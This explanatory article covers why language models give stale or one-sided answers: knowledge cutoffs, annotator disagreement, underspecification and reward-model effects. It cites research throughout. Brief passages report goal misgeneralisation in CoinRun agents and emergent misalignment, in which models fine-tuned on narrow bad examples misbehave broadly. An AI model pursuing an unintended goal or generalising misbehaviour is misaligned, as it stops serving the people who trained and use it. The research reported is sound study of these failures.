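# How AI systems fail when their training data is ambiguous or has been overtaken by events

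## What do ambiguous and outdated training data mean?

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learns from text that its developer collected up to some date. From then on its contents stay fixed, while the world keeps changing and people keep typing questions whose meaning depends on things they leave out. Ask such a model "Who was the president?" and there are hundreds of true answers, because the question comes without a date or a country. (It need not even be about a country. Companies and tennis clubs have presidents too.)

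A model can also fail on a question that has exactly one right answer, because its training data is out of date. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-2, an early Meta model with training data up to September 2022, who governs Pennsylvania in 2024. The model answered Wolf. Tom Wolf was governor when the data ended, but Josh Shapiro took over in January 2023. "Wolf" is a stale answer, which means it was correct at an earlier date and the model gives it as if it still were. The question about the president is ambiguous, so the model may pick one reading, such as the last American president, when the asker was thinking of France in 1965.

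### From training text to answer

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model processes a very large corpus of web pages, books and code, and at each point predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the text that actually came next slightly more probable. If "the governor of Pennsylvania" comes just before "Tom Wolf" in many sentences, the model learns to give "Tom Wolf" a high probability after those words, and the weights store the fact as a by-product. In post-training, developers train the same network further on sample conversations and ratings of its replies, until it follows instructions and behaves as an assistant.

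A model's stored knowledge is what it can state from its weights alone, without documents or search. Its context is the text it receives when someone uses it: instructions, the conversation so far, attached documents and search results. If a user pastes a newspaper article about Governor Shapiro into the conversation, Llama-2 can take the right name from the article, although its weights still favour Wolf. This kind of disagreement between stored knowledge and context is called a knowledge conflict. The term also covers contradictions between two documents in the context.

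An agent is a model that acts over several steps through tools such as shell commands or web requests. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles its context and runs its tool calls. Most of an agent's context comes from the harness, whereas most of a chatbot's comes from the user, so the harness's developers decide whether an agent is given even today's date.

### How old the newest models are

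The training cutoff is the latest date represented in a model's training data. Developers usually publish a "knowledge cutoff", which can be earlier. For Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists July 2025 as the end of the training data, while the comparison table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists February 2025 as the knowledge cutoff. The training data includes text from the five months in between, but presumably too little for reliable answers about that period.

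A model's effective cutoff is the date up to which it knows a given subject well, and this date can differ between subjects. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) gives a cutoff of March 2026 but warns that in some domains, which it does not list, the model's knowledge may be limited to January 2025, fourteen months earlier.

The table below compares the published cutoffs of recent models with their release dates. The cutoffs for the September models come from the developers' publications, including OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates the Gemini card to 2 September, and LLM Reference's *GPT-6 Models by OpenAI* gives the day GPT-6 Astra launched. The November rows come from TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup compiled from the vendors' pages. Where a developer gives only a month, the table shows the gap between cutoff and release as a range.

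| Model | Published knowledge cutoff | Release | Gap at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 2 to 3 months |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | 2 September 2026 (date of card) | 5 to 6 months |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, weaker domains | January 2025 | 2 September 2026 (date of card) | 19 to 20 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 126 days |
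| Claude Fable 5.2 | June 2026 | 9 November 2026 | 4 to 5 months |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 18 May 2026 | 17 November 2026 | 183 days |

A newer model's training data can be barely more recent than its predecessor's. Fable 5.2 came out ten weeks after Fable 5.1 with the same cutoff month, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out 75 days after GPT-6 Astra with a cutoff only 18 days later. Both newer models were therefore more out of date at release than their predecessors had been at theirs.

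The gap between a model's training data and the present is also smallest at release. Anthropic has committed not to retire Fable 5.1 before 1 September 2027, when its stored knowledge will be at least fourteen months old. Customers often want a model that doesn't change, and a business that has tested its product on one version has good reason to keep it. OpenAI offers locked versions, called "snapshots", so that performance and behaviour remain consistent. All three September models accept about a million tokens of context, enough for several long novels, which leaves plenty of room to add information about events since their training data ended.

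### Ambiguity

An input is ambiguous when it has two or more readings with different correct answers and doesn't include the facts needed to decide between them. For example, the answer to "Who was the president?" depends on the country and the date, which the question doesn't specify. Underspecification is the lack of information needed to identify one intended answer, action or learned rule.

Missing information makes a question ambiguous only if the answer depends on it. "How many days are there in March?" leaves out the year, but the answer is the same every year. The same question about February is ambiguous because the answer changes in leap years. The different readings must also be plausible, since a determined reader can find a second meaning in almost any sentence ("What is the capital of France?" could be asking for the letter F). People who build tests of ambiguity have to judge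 which readings are plausible before they can score anything. The ambiguity may come from a name, a word, the grammar or a missing circumstance. One remedy is a clarifying question, in which the system asks the user which reading they meant.

Training examples can be ambiguous in the same sense. Someone who has seen only red apples and green pears cannot tell from these alone whether "apple" refers to a colour or a kind of fruit. Both rules fit every example, but they would give different answers for a green apple. A model trained on such examples still learns some rule, and its developer may not find out which until a case like the green apple comes up in use.

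### When a fact is outdated

For facts that change, it helps to write the date into the notation. Let *f* be a fact in the sense of a slot to fill, made of an entity and a relation, such as "Pennsylvania, governor". Let *a(f, t)* be the correct answer at time *t*. Then *a(f, September 2022)* is Wolf and *a(f, 2024)* is Shapiro. The fact *f* is outdated for a model when

*a(f, cutoff) ≠ a(f, now)*.

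Elbadry and colleagues used this definition to build a dataset of 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts of four kinds: who heads a government, coaches a team, chairs an organisation or owns a company. For each fact, they took the full sequence of holders, with start and end dates, from Wikidata, an open database of structured facts. A holder is the correct answer from the first day of a tenure until the day before it ends, so a handover never produces two right answers. They left out questions about vacancies between two holders. They set "now" to 27 April 2026, the date of their copy of Wikidata.

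By this definition, the same fact can be outdated for one model and current for another. The governor of Pennsylvania, for example, is an outdated fact for Llama-2 but a current one for a model whose data ended in 2024. The definition compares only the answer when the model's data ended with the answer when someone asks. For a model whose data ended in 2019, the American presidency was therefore outdated throughout Joe Biden's term but stopped being outdated when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, even though the model had not changed. A question that specifies a date, such as who was governor of the Bank of England in 2014, always has the same answer (Mark Carney).

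This definition suits facts that change in steps, such as who holds an office or owns a company. It works less well for a city's population, which changes daily. A strict comparison would make every stored figure outdated within hours, so such facts would need some tolerance. The definition also doesn't cover facts that had no value at the cutoff. A model whose data ended in June 2026 has no stored answer to who won that summer's football World Cup, because the final was in July, so its knowledge is missing rather than outdated.

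A model can also give a stale answer about a fact that has not changed since its training cutoff. Elbadry and colleagues asked Llama-2 who owned the laptop maker Dynabook in 2020 and got "Toshiba", when the owner was Sharp. The year 2020 is well before the model's cutoff, and they class the fact as unchanged since then. They call this error, in which the model returns an older owner, an anachronism. An old fact can remain common in the training data even after the correction appears there, for instance when most of the text about a subject predates the change.

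### Where the two problems meet

"Who is the governor of Pennsylvania?" is clear to a person, who takes "is" to mean today. The model's training text also uses the present tense, but there each "is" refers to the day someone wrote the sentence. Unless the context contains a date, the model has to supply *t* itself, and *t* could be the present or any earlier year in the corpus. Leaving out the date therefore makes a question about an outdated fact ambiguous, because *a(f, t)* has several values and the input doesn't determine which one is meant.

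Stating the date in a question solves only part of the problem, because a model that has the right *t* may still lack the value of *a(f, t)*. Elbadry and colleagues put "2024" in their question about Pennsylvania and still got Wolf. A year can also be too coarse. When an office changes hands in July, "Who held it in 2023?" has two correct answers, which is presumably why Elbadry and colleagues excluded mid-year transitions from their questions.

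The overlap comes from the training data. In a corpus of text from 2010 to 2022, "the governor of Pennsylvania" refers to Ed Rendell, Tom Corbett or Tom Wolf, depending on the date. Each reference was correct when it was written, but with the dates removed, the corpus contains three conflicting answers to the question of who the governor is.

### Three ways in which the world can move

People who work on prediction systems, such as spam filters or credit scores, have long had names for the ways new data can differ from a model's training data. The names depend on whether the change is in the inputs, the frequency of the outcomes, or the relationship between inputs and outcomes.

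Covariate shift is a change in the inputs a system receives, while the correct output for each input stays the same. Suppose a supermarket installs a till that recognises fruit by camera, and trains it in July on peaches and berries. In October, customers bring quinces. The correct label for a quince has not changed since July, but the training data included hardly any quinces.

Prior shift is a change in how common each outcome is. Flu looks much the same in January and July, but is far more common in January. In an invented example, 80% of people with flu have both a cough and a fever, compared with 10% of people without it. If 20% of a doctor's patients have flu in January, then out of 100 patients, 16 have flu and both symptoms, and 8 have both symptoms but no flu. A patient with both symptoms therefore has a 16/24, or about 67%, chance of having flu. In July, when only 1% of patients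 have flu, an average of 0.8 patients in 100 have flu and both symptoms, and 9.9 have both symptoms but no flu, so the chance falls to about 7%. A system that learned its probabilities in January would diagnose far too much flu in summer.

Concept drift is a change over time in which output is correct for a given input. For example, when the post office raises its prices, a letter of the same weight needs a different stamp. Sending more letters, or letters of unfamiliar shapes, would not be concept drift, because the correct stamp for any given letter would stay the same. An outdated fact in a language model is concept drift because the same words now require a different name in response. If flu simply becomes more common, a doctor can correct the resulting errors by adjusting the odds of each diagnosis. But reweighting old postage tables cannot produce the new price, which has to come from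 outside them.

### Neither failure is confabulation

A confabulation is an invented answer that was never correct under any reading of the question. By contrast, an answer to the wrong reading would be correct if the asker had meant something else, and a stale answer would have been correct if the question had come earlier. Clarifying the question or checking the date therefore doesn't show where a confabulation came from. Everyday usage calls all three failures "hallucination", and so does some of the research literature. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) counts both the ageing of training data and conflicting information within it among the causes of hallucination.

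Elbadry and colleagues separated stale answers from confabulated ones by checking each answer against the list of past and present holders. When Llama-2 named Bilić as the 2026 coach of the football club NK Lokomotiva, they classed the answer as a confabulation because he does not appear in the club's timeline. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a network's internal activations, to distinguish the two kinds of answer in six models, and tested it on facts left out of its training. Given one answer of each kind, the probe ranked the pair correctly 96% of the time on average, with a range of 89% to 99%, where chance would be 50%.

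The parts of the network that retrieve facts followed almost the same course whether the model gave an outdated fact or invented one, with correlations above 0.81. The researchers think this explains why a model's confidence in its output does not separate the two. A user therefore cannot tell an outdated fact from an invented one by how fluent or assured the sentence sounds.

The six models had cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024, so they were already old when the paper came out in 2026, and the result may not carry over to current systems. The sorting also depends on Wikidata, so an answer naming a real coach would count as a fabrication if Wikidata's editors had forgotten to list him.

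## Why does a model settle on one reading when its training data allow several?

Training data can allow several answers because the same input appears with different labels, or because every example fits more than one rule, as with the red apples and green pears. In both cases, the trained model usually behaves as if the data had allowed only one answer. For conflicting labels, a short calculation shows why.

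### Sixty labels against forty

Suppose a training set contains the same question 100 times. The people who labelled it answered A 60 times and B 40 times, because they read it differently. Language models and most classifiers train on cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the label in the data. If the model gives A the probability *p* and B the probability 1 − *p*, its average loss over the 100 examples is

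*L(p) = −0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p)*.

At *p* = 0.9 the loss is 0.98, because the 40 examples labelled B each add a large loss. At *p* = 0.5 it is 0.69. The derivative, −0.6/*p* + 0.4/(1 − *p*), is zero at *p* = 0.6, where the loss reaches its minimum of 0.67, so the best predictor reproduces the proportions in the data.

The minority reading is lost only when the system turns the model's probabilities into an answer. If the system always picks the likeliest output, it returns A every time, and everyone who meant B gets a wrong answer. It could instead sample, drawing A 60% of the time and B 40%. If users mean A and B in the same proportions as the labellers did, sampling is right for 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of them, while always answering A is right for 60%. A developer who measures accuracy therefore has a good reason to make the system always answer A. Many systems fall between the two, sampling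 after a setting called temperature has sharpened the probabilities. A temperature of 0.5 turns 60/40 into about 69/31, and a temperature of zero turns it into 100/0.

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on a mixture of this kind. They wrote equal numbers of replies to 375 multiple-choice questions in the voices of two characters, Alice and Bob. After training, the model replied as each character with a probability near 0.5, matching the derivation. The researchers later realised they had measured accuracy at temperature zero, which seemed to magnify small imbalances between the two.

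Real text rarely contains 100 identical inputs, so a model combines evidence from similar ones, and the surrounding words often change which reading is most likely. The model also learns how common each reading is in its training data, which may differ from how common it is among users. If most of the text about a subject comes from people who mean A, the model settles on A even on a website where nearly everyone means B.

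### How labelling removes the disagreement

Developers often remove disagreement between labellers before training the model. They commonly have three or five people label each example and keep only the majority label. If all 100 labellers of the question above voted, A would win, every training example would be labelled A, and the best value of *p* would be 1. With a smaller panel, chance can change the result. Five people drawn from a population that splits 60/40 in favour of A produce a majority for B about 32% of the time.

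*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) measured how much disagreement small panels of annotators miss. In natural language inference, people read a short description and judge whether a statement about it is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. The researchers took 3,113 items from two existing test sets, choosing those on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed. They added 1,532 items from a related task about explaining events in a story, and collected 100 new labels for every item, 464,500 in all. To keep out careless workers, they mixed in questions with known answers and blocked anyone who scored below 75% on them.

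In one item, a person glides with a huge parachute at sunrise, and the statement is that the person is falling to safety. The original panel voted three to two for "definitely correct", but the new labels split 50 to 50 between that and "neither". In another item, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the statement is that she is listening to music. The original vote was also three to two for "definitely correct", but 93 of the 100 new labels were "neither", perhaps because the headphones could have been off. Collecting more labels corrected the one for the headphones item, but only made it clearer that the parachute item has no single correct label.

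The majority answer changed for 25% of the low-agreement items from one test set and 32% from the other. Nie and colleagues had picked these items because annotators had disagreed on them, so the changes amount to only 3.8% and 5.1% of the full test sets. Language models of the time scored about 90% on the items with the most agreement and about 50% on those with the least.

Some disagreement between annotators is noise, and majority voting helps reduce it. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), language models' labels generally agreed better with the majority label of three human coders than with the individual coders' labels. But noise should average out as researchers collect more labels, and *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) notes, in its review of earlier research, that disagreement in natural language inference persists even with more ratings.

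In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on the majority labels in HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 social media posts. Three crowdworkers had labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. BERT matched the majority label on 80% of the test posts where the workers had been unanimous and on 58% of those where they had disagreed. When it was wrong about a post on the border between hateful and offensive, its average confidence was still 0.71.

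They also trained a version on the vote proportions, so that a two-to-one vote became 0.67 and 0.33. Accuracy on disputed posts stayed at 58%, though confidence in the wrong answers fell to 0.65. We would expect this from the 60/40 case, since the most likely label is the same whether the model has learned 0.67 or 1. The test is also a little unfair to any model, because it counts the majority of three people as the truth, even on posts where a different three might well have voted the other way.

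### What post-training adds

In chatbot post-training, annotators compare pairs of replies, and developers train a reward model, a network that scores replies, to predict which one people prefer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, found that annotators' preferences diverged on 39% of the pairs in one such dataset and 24% in another. About a fifth of the disagreements involved an underspecified task. One prompt asked the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one reply, the chatbot described itself as a robust and scalable server, while in the other it displayed a command prompt and asked what to do next. Both are reasonable readings of the request. Yet the reward models favoured one reply on disputed pairs about as strongly as on pairs where annotators agreed, even when the researchers trained them on every annotator's label instead of the majority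 label.

Even if a reward model recorded the split among annotators perfectly, the chatbot trained on it wouldn't preserve that split. Under the formula most developers use, the probability that a person prefers A to B is the logistic function of the difference between the two rewards. A 60/40 split therefore corresponds to a difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Developers then train the chatbot to earn high rewards, usually with a penalty for drifting from the original model. Under that penalty, the optimal chatbot gives each reply a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(reward/β), where β is the weight of the penalty. If the original model chose A and B equally often and β is 0.1, the odds in favour of A become 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, so the chatbot chooses A about 98% of the time.

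Reasoning models also train on problems with one checkable answer, such as mathematics, and this may make them worse at noticing that people disagree. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, asked models with 8 to 671 billion parameters to predict how annotators had split over hate speech, emotions and the quality of chatbot replies. Reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 family beat comparable conventional chatbots in 62% of comparisons on a random sample, which contained many items that people agreed about, but in only 18% on the most disputed items. These models date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may do better.

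Asking a model several times doesn't necessarily reveal the other readings. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) gave coding models short programming exercises with incomplete descriptions. All ten programs a model wrote for an exercise were equivalent on 50.3% to 73.0% of one set of exercises, depending on the model and the version of the benchmark. In those cases, comparing the programs would not reveal that the description was incomplete.

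### When every example fits several rules

Developers can detect conflicting labels in the raw data, but when every example fits two rules, they can read the whole dataset without finding anything wrong. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) explains that the rule a model learns then depends on its inductive bias, which is its tendency to favour some solutions over others.

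D'Amour, Heller and colleagues showed how much underspecification matters in practice in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They called a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out test examples, which come from the same source as the training data but are not used in training.

Their simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/*D*, where β is now the rate of transmission and *D* is the number of days a person stays infectious, so early case counts reveal only the difference between β and 1/*D*. Infections grow at a rate of 0.2 a day if β = 0.3 and *D* = 10, and also if β = 0.7 and *D* = 2. Both pairs of values fit the first weeks equally well, but in the standard equations about 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the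 first pair and about 5% with the second. In the researchers' simulations, the forecast depended on the value of *D* from which the fitting procedure started.

Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a neural network that classifies images, on the same photographs with the same settings. They changed only the random seed, a number that determines arbitrary details such as the initial weights. On ordinary test photographs the copies performed almost identically, with a mean accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, mean accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs did not predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

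In an experiment with language models, D'Amour and colleagues pre-trained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The 100 resulting models did about equally well on the standard test. But when the researchers measured how closely each model's associations between professions and gender tracked American employment statistics, the correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Some models relied on stereotypes far more than others, and their test scores provided no basis for choosing between them.

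When training data allow several rules, an arbitrary detail of training, such as the random seed, can determine which one a model learns. D'Amour and colleagues trained copies of a model that disagreed with one another, which means that the data had not determined the rule. A misleading clue in the data causes a different problem. In one collection of skin photographs, doctors had drawn ink marks around lesions they judged to be cancerous, so a classifier could score better by relying on the ink. Retraining with another seed would probably give another classifier that relies on ink.

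### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example of an ambiguous goal comes from CoinRun, a video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts on the far left of a level, avoids obstacles and collects a coin on the far right. Researchers train agents to play it by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and the training algorithm makes the rewarded ones more likely. Only the coin earns a reward, but it is always at the end of the level, so an agent gets the same reward whether it learns to reach the coin or to go to the end.

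Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the end, then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They called this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent had kept its skills but applied them to the wrong goal. To test whether the agent was aiming for the end wall, they made the wall permeable. The agent ran through it and kept going right in all 114 trials in which it got that far.

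*CoinRun* (2023) reports a re-test in which an agent trained in the same way collected the coin in 59.13% of levels where the coin was placed at random. A baseline agent, included to measure how often an agent picks up the coin in passing, collected it in 55.50%. Without that comparison, the first score would have made the failure look milder.

In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had generalised by colour. Its reward had not favoured colour over shape, and whether the gem was a mistake depends on what the developer wanted. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally defines a training environment as ambiguous between two objectives if the same behaviours are optimal for both in every situation used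 for training. An agent trained in such an environment may pursue the unintended objective in new situations.

### Recent evidence from language models

The BERT and CoinRun experiments are now old. Repeating the BERT experiment with a current frontier model would require pre-training it several times, which is presumably why recent work concentrates on the stages of training that need less compute.

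Barzdukas and colleagues used their Alice and Bob model to build a language version of CoinRun. Each question carried the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". Alice answered correctly under label A and refused under label B, and Bob did the reverse. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, but only on questions with label A. Accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%. On the same kind of question with label B, it fell from 40% to zero, because the model now nearly always replied as Alice. They saw the same pattern in several other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

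The failure is artificial because neither character had ever answered under both labels, but it separates the choice of rule from a lack of ability. The paper also proves a result about an idealised mixture of behaviours. If two behaviours tie for the highest reward and another earns less, training increases the lead of whichever of the two was already more common, so equal reward doesn't preserve both readings.

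In emergent misalignment, a less contrived case, a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples also behaves badly on unrelated prompts. The examples fit both "misbehave on this task" and "misbehave in general". Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activations before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. Earlier training therefore seems to influence which rule the model learns.

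Researchers disagree about how robust this effect is. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first appeared to correct the bad behaviour almost immediately, but this result turned out to depend largely on the length of the responses in the data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the reason for such broad generalisation as contested.

### Would more varied data solve the problem?

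More varied training examples mostly fix the problem in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. Varied examples work when somebody has noticed that two rules fit the training data, can build a case where the rules give different answers, and knows which answer is right.

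A model that has learned the wrong goal can be hard to spot because it can still score well on ordinary tests. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tested several training methods in two mazes where the intended goal was to reach a piece of cheese. Under every method and every mix of levels, agents scored well on levels where the intended goal and a substitute goal called for the same behaviour. Only levels where the two goals called for different behaviour showed which agents had learned the wrong one.

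More data of the same general kind helps less. D'Amour and colleagues repeated their image experiment with a larger classifier, pre-trained on about 300 million images. It classified 55.5% of pixelated photographs correctly, compared with 19.7% for ResNet-50. But its 30 copies still diverged on photographs with altered contrast, where their accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.9 points, compared with 0.1 points on the ordinary test.

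More examples don't resolve a question whose labels split 60/40 between answers A and B. With 10,000 labels instead of 100, the standard error of the estimate falls from about 5 percentage points to 0.5, but the estimate is still 60%. Another fact in the input would help. If the question is which storey of a building is the first floor, and Americans answered A and Britons answered B, adding the country turns one ambiguous question into two clear ones. The system then needs to know the country when someone poses the question, and if it doesn't, it may have to ask.

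When people disagree about values, a platform that classifies posts has to choose whose judgment to apply, and even complete information won't settle that choice. Muhumuza and colleagues built a version of their classifier with a separate output for each of 106 annotators, so that it could learn where each of them drew the line between offensive and hateful. They had to average the outputs to get one verdict per post, and accuracy on disputed posts fell to 54.5%.

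Developers also can't collect examples from a year that hasn't happened yet. Barzdukas and colleagues built another model whose behaviour depended on whether a task was dated 2024, 2025, 2026 or 2027. Training it on 2025 tasks improved its performance on those tasks, but it still performed poorly on tasks from 2026 and 2027. Further training on 2026 tasks improved its performance on that year's tasks and left its performance on 2027 tasks as poor as before.

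## Why does a model repeat a fact that is no longer true?

A stale answer can have two causes. The fact may have changed after the training cutoff, so the new answer was never in the data. Or it may have changed before the cutoff, while most of the training text still gives the old answer. Both causes can affect the same question. When Elbadry and colleagues asked Llama-2 who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, it answered Thomas Tuchel. The right answer was Luis Enrique, who arrived in 2023, after the model's September 2022 cutoff. But Tuchel had left in 2020, and the club had hired two other coaches between his departure and the cutoff.

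The six models in Elbadry and colleagues' study gave 850 outdated answers about facts that had changed since their cutoffs. In 454 of these (53%), the model named a holder who had already left by the cutoff, so the answer would have been wrong even on the last day the training data covered.

The remedy depends on the cause. If the name changed after the training cutoff, the new name has to come from outside the model. If the weights contain both names, a better-worded question may be enough to get the new one.

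### Changes after the cutoff

Suppose that facts of some kind last four years on average, and that each is equally likely to change in any month, however long it has already lasted. About one in 48 then changes each month. After 12 months the share still correct is (47/48)^12, or about 78%. Dividing time into ever shorter steps gives the general formula. If *m* is the mean duration of a fact and *d* is the time since the cutoff, the share of facts that are outdated is

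*1 − e^(−d/m)*.

Only the ratio of *d* to *m* matters, so the same model can be badly out of date on one subject and almost current on another.

| Mean duration | Outdated after 6 months | After 12 months | After 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months (say, a football coach) | 28% | 49% | 63% |
| 4 years (say, a head of government) | 12% | 22% | 31% |
| 20 years (say, a monarch) | 2% | 5% | 7% |

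Of the facts Claude Fable 5.1 learned that stay true for four years on average, about a quarter will be out of date by September 2027, the earliest date the model could be retired.

The rate of change is rarely constant. If every office had a fixed four-year term, with starting dates spread evenly and no re-elections, 25% would change hands in 12 months and 37.5% in 18, slightly more than the formula gives. The error is larger when changes cluster on known dates. A model will probably name the right American president for four years if its data ended just after an inauguration, but it may be wrong within days if its data ended just before one. Medical recommendations, the subject of *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025), also tend to change suddenly, when a new guideline comes out.

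A single average for *m* can also mislead, because the short-lived facts in a mixed set go out of date first. The outdated share therefore rises quickly and then more slowly.

The formula can help check claims about how fast knowledge ages. Mohsin and colleagues define the staleness of a fact as the probability that it is outdated when someone asks, given that it was true at the cutoff. They cite a 2021 paper for the claim that staleness can exceed 0.5 within months in time-sensitive domains, and describe no measurement of their own. If facts change at a constant rate, half are outdated after six months only if they last an average of 6/ln 2, or about 8.7 months. Prices or league tables could change that quickly, but few presidents or company owners are replaced so soon.

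### Nine hundred pages against one hundred

Suppose a company changed its chief executive a year before the cutoff, and the training data contain 900 pages that name the old one and 100 that name the new one. As with the labels split 60/40, the prediction that minimises the loss reproduces the proportions in the data, so it gives the old name a probability of 90%. A system that always picks the most likely name is wrong every time, even though 100 of the pages it was trained on had the right answer.

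If the web produces 100 pages a year about whoever holds a job, an executive who served nine years will have 900 pages, and the successor will need nine years to match that. Pages about a long-serving predecessor can therefore outnumber pages about the successor in the training data of several generations of models.

Putting a date in the question can reverse the result without any change to the model's weights. Suppose "2026" appears on 60 of the 100 newer pages and on 9 of the 900 older ones, perhaps in plans for the future. Of the pages that mention 2026, 60 name the new executive and 9 name the old one, so the best prediction after "As of 2026" gives the new name a probability of 87%.

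A model's answer depends on more than how many pages name each person. A page about a new executive often mentions the old one, developers repeat some sources more than others during training, and post-training changes the answers further. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, looked for this pattern in four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, none of which had been through post-training. They used Wikidata records of 8,746 handovers between 2010 and 2024 among heads of state and government, chief executives, chairpersons and head coaches. For each handover, they compared the probabilities the models gave the old and new names after an undated question, and again after a question dated within the new holder's term.

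The analysis first excluded every handover for which the model gave the new name a very low probability even when the question included the date, since the model may not have learned that name. This left 28% to 66% of the handovers, depending on the model. In 4.1% to 10.3% of those, the model favored the old name when the question had no date and the new name when it did. Adding a one-line prefix with the date restored the newer name in 61% to 81% of these conflicts.

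Across all 8,746 handovers, including some a model may never have learned, the old name beat the new one on the undated question in 53% to 54% of cases. The conflicts were most common for heads of state, at 7% to 24%. In the three larger models, conflicts peaked for changes in 2020 and 2021, and Llama 3.1, which has a later cutoff than the others, also had many from 2022 onwards. People have had less time to write about recent changes, so this pattern fits an explanation based on frequency. But Hossain and colleagues didn't count documents, and they call their test of that explanation indirect.

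They also looked for where in the network the date makes a difference. They ran the dated question, copied the model's internal activations at one layer, and pasted them into a run of the undated question. The most effective layer was in the upper part of each network, and pasting activations there changed the answer in 72% to 85% of conflicts. The newer name was evidently available in the weights, but the models didn't retrieve it when the question had no date.

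### Do current models still do this?

*ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 67 models, many of them current, on Vietnam's administrative reform of 1 July 2025, which reduced the country's 63 provinces to 34, abolished all 696 districts and replaced 10,035 wards with 3,321. The researchers gave each model the name of an old ward with its old district and province, and asked which province the ward was in. When the question mentioned the 2025 reorganisation, 20 models named the new province at least half the time, and the researchers counted these as knowing about the reform.

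When the question didn't mention the reform or a date, 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone in at most 11% of their answers. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 52%. Starting the question with a recent month and year raised six models to 100%, though Claude Haiku 5.5 reached only 20%. The models weren't just copying the old province from the question, because 19 of the 20 still gave the new province alone in at most 11% of their answers when an undated question left out the old one. Some answers that failed this strict test were still useful. Claude Fable 5.1, for instance, often gave the old province and then added that it had changed.

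An old address is also ambiguous, because someone who asks about a ward in a district that no longer exists may want to know which province it used to be in. Phan and Nguyen therefore asked about 120 wards by their new names, without the old district. All of these names had also existed before the reform. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 then put the new province first in 85% to 93% of their answers, so the old address had apparently led them to interpret the question as being about the old province. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave only the old province for 82% of the names, and Haiku 5.5 did so for 49%.

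The models were also much less accurate on the details of the reform than on its outline. Even when the question mentioned the reorganisation, Opus 5.5 named the right new ward 65% of the time, compared with 46% for Fable 5.1 and 40% for GPT-6. Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek and two others named the right new province for 68% to 84% of the old wards, but the right new ward for at most 4%. Many news reports listed the merged provinces, but few people wrote about any single ward, and most wards don't have a Vietnamese Wikipedia article. Phan and Nguyen think older text may outweigh newer text here, but they did not measure the training data.

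### Why stated and effective cutoffs differ

If old text can outweigh new text on one fact, it can also do so across a whole subject, which makes the model's effective cutoff for that subject earlier than its stated one. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) measured effective cutoffs by comparing a model's perplexity on versions of the same Wikipedia articles from different months. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss per token, and it is lower when a model predicts a text better. The month whose versions had the lowest perplexity was the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

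"Dated Data: Tracing Knowledge Cutoffs in Large Language Models" traces mismatches between models' actual and reported knowledge cutoffs to two features of the training data. Developers take much of their text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and even a recent copy contains many old pages, including outdated versions of Wikipedia articles. The software developers use to remove duplicates also misses texts that differ only slightly. If ten websites copied an article about a company in 2019 and each changed a line, all ten copies may survive, alongside one current version that names the new chief executive.

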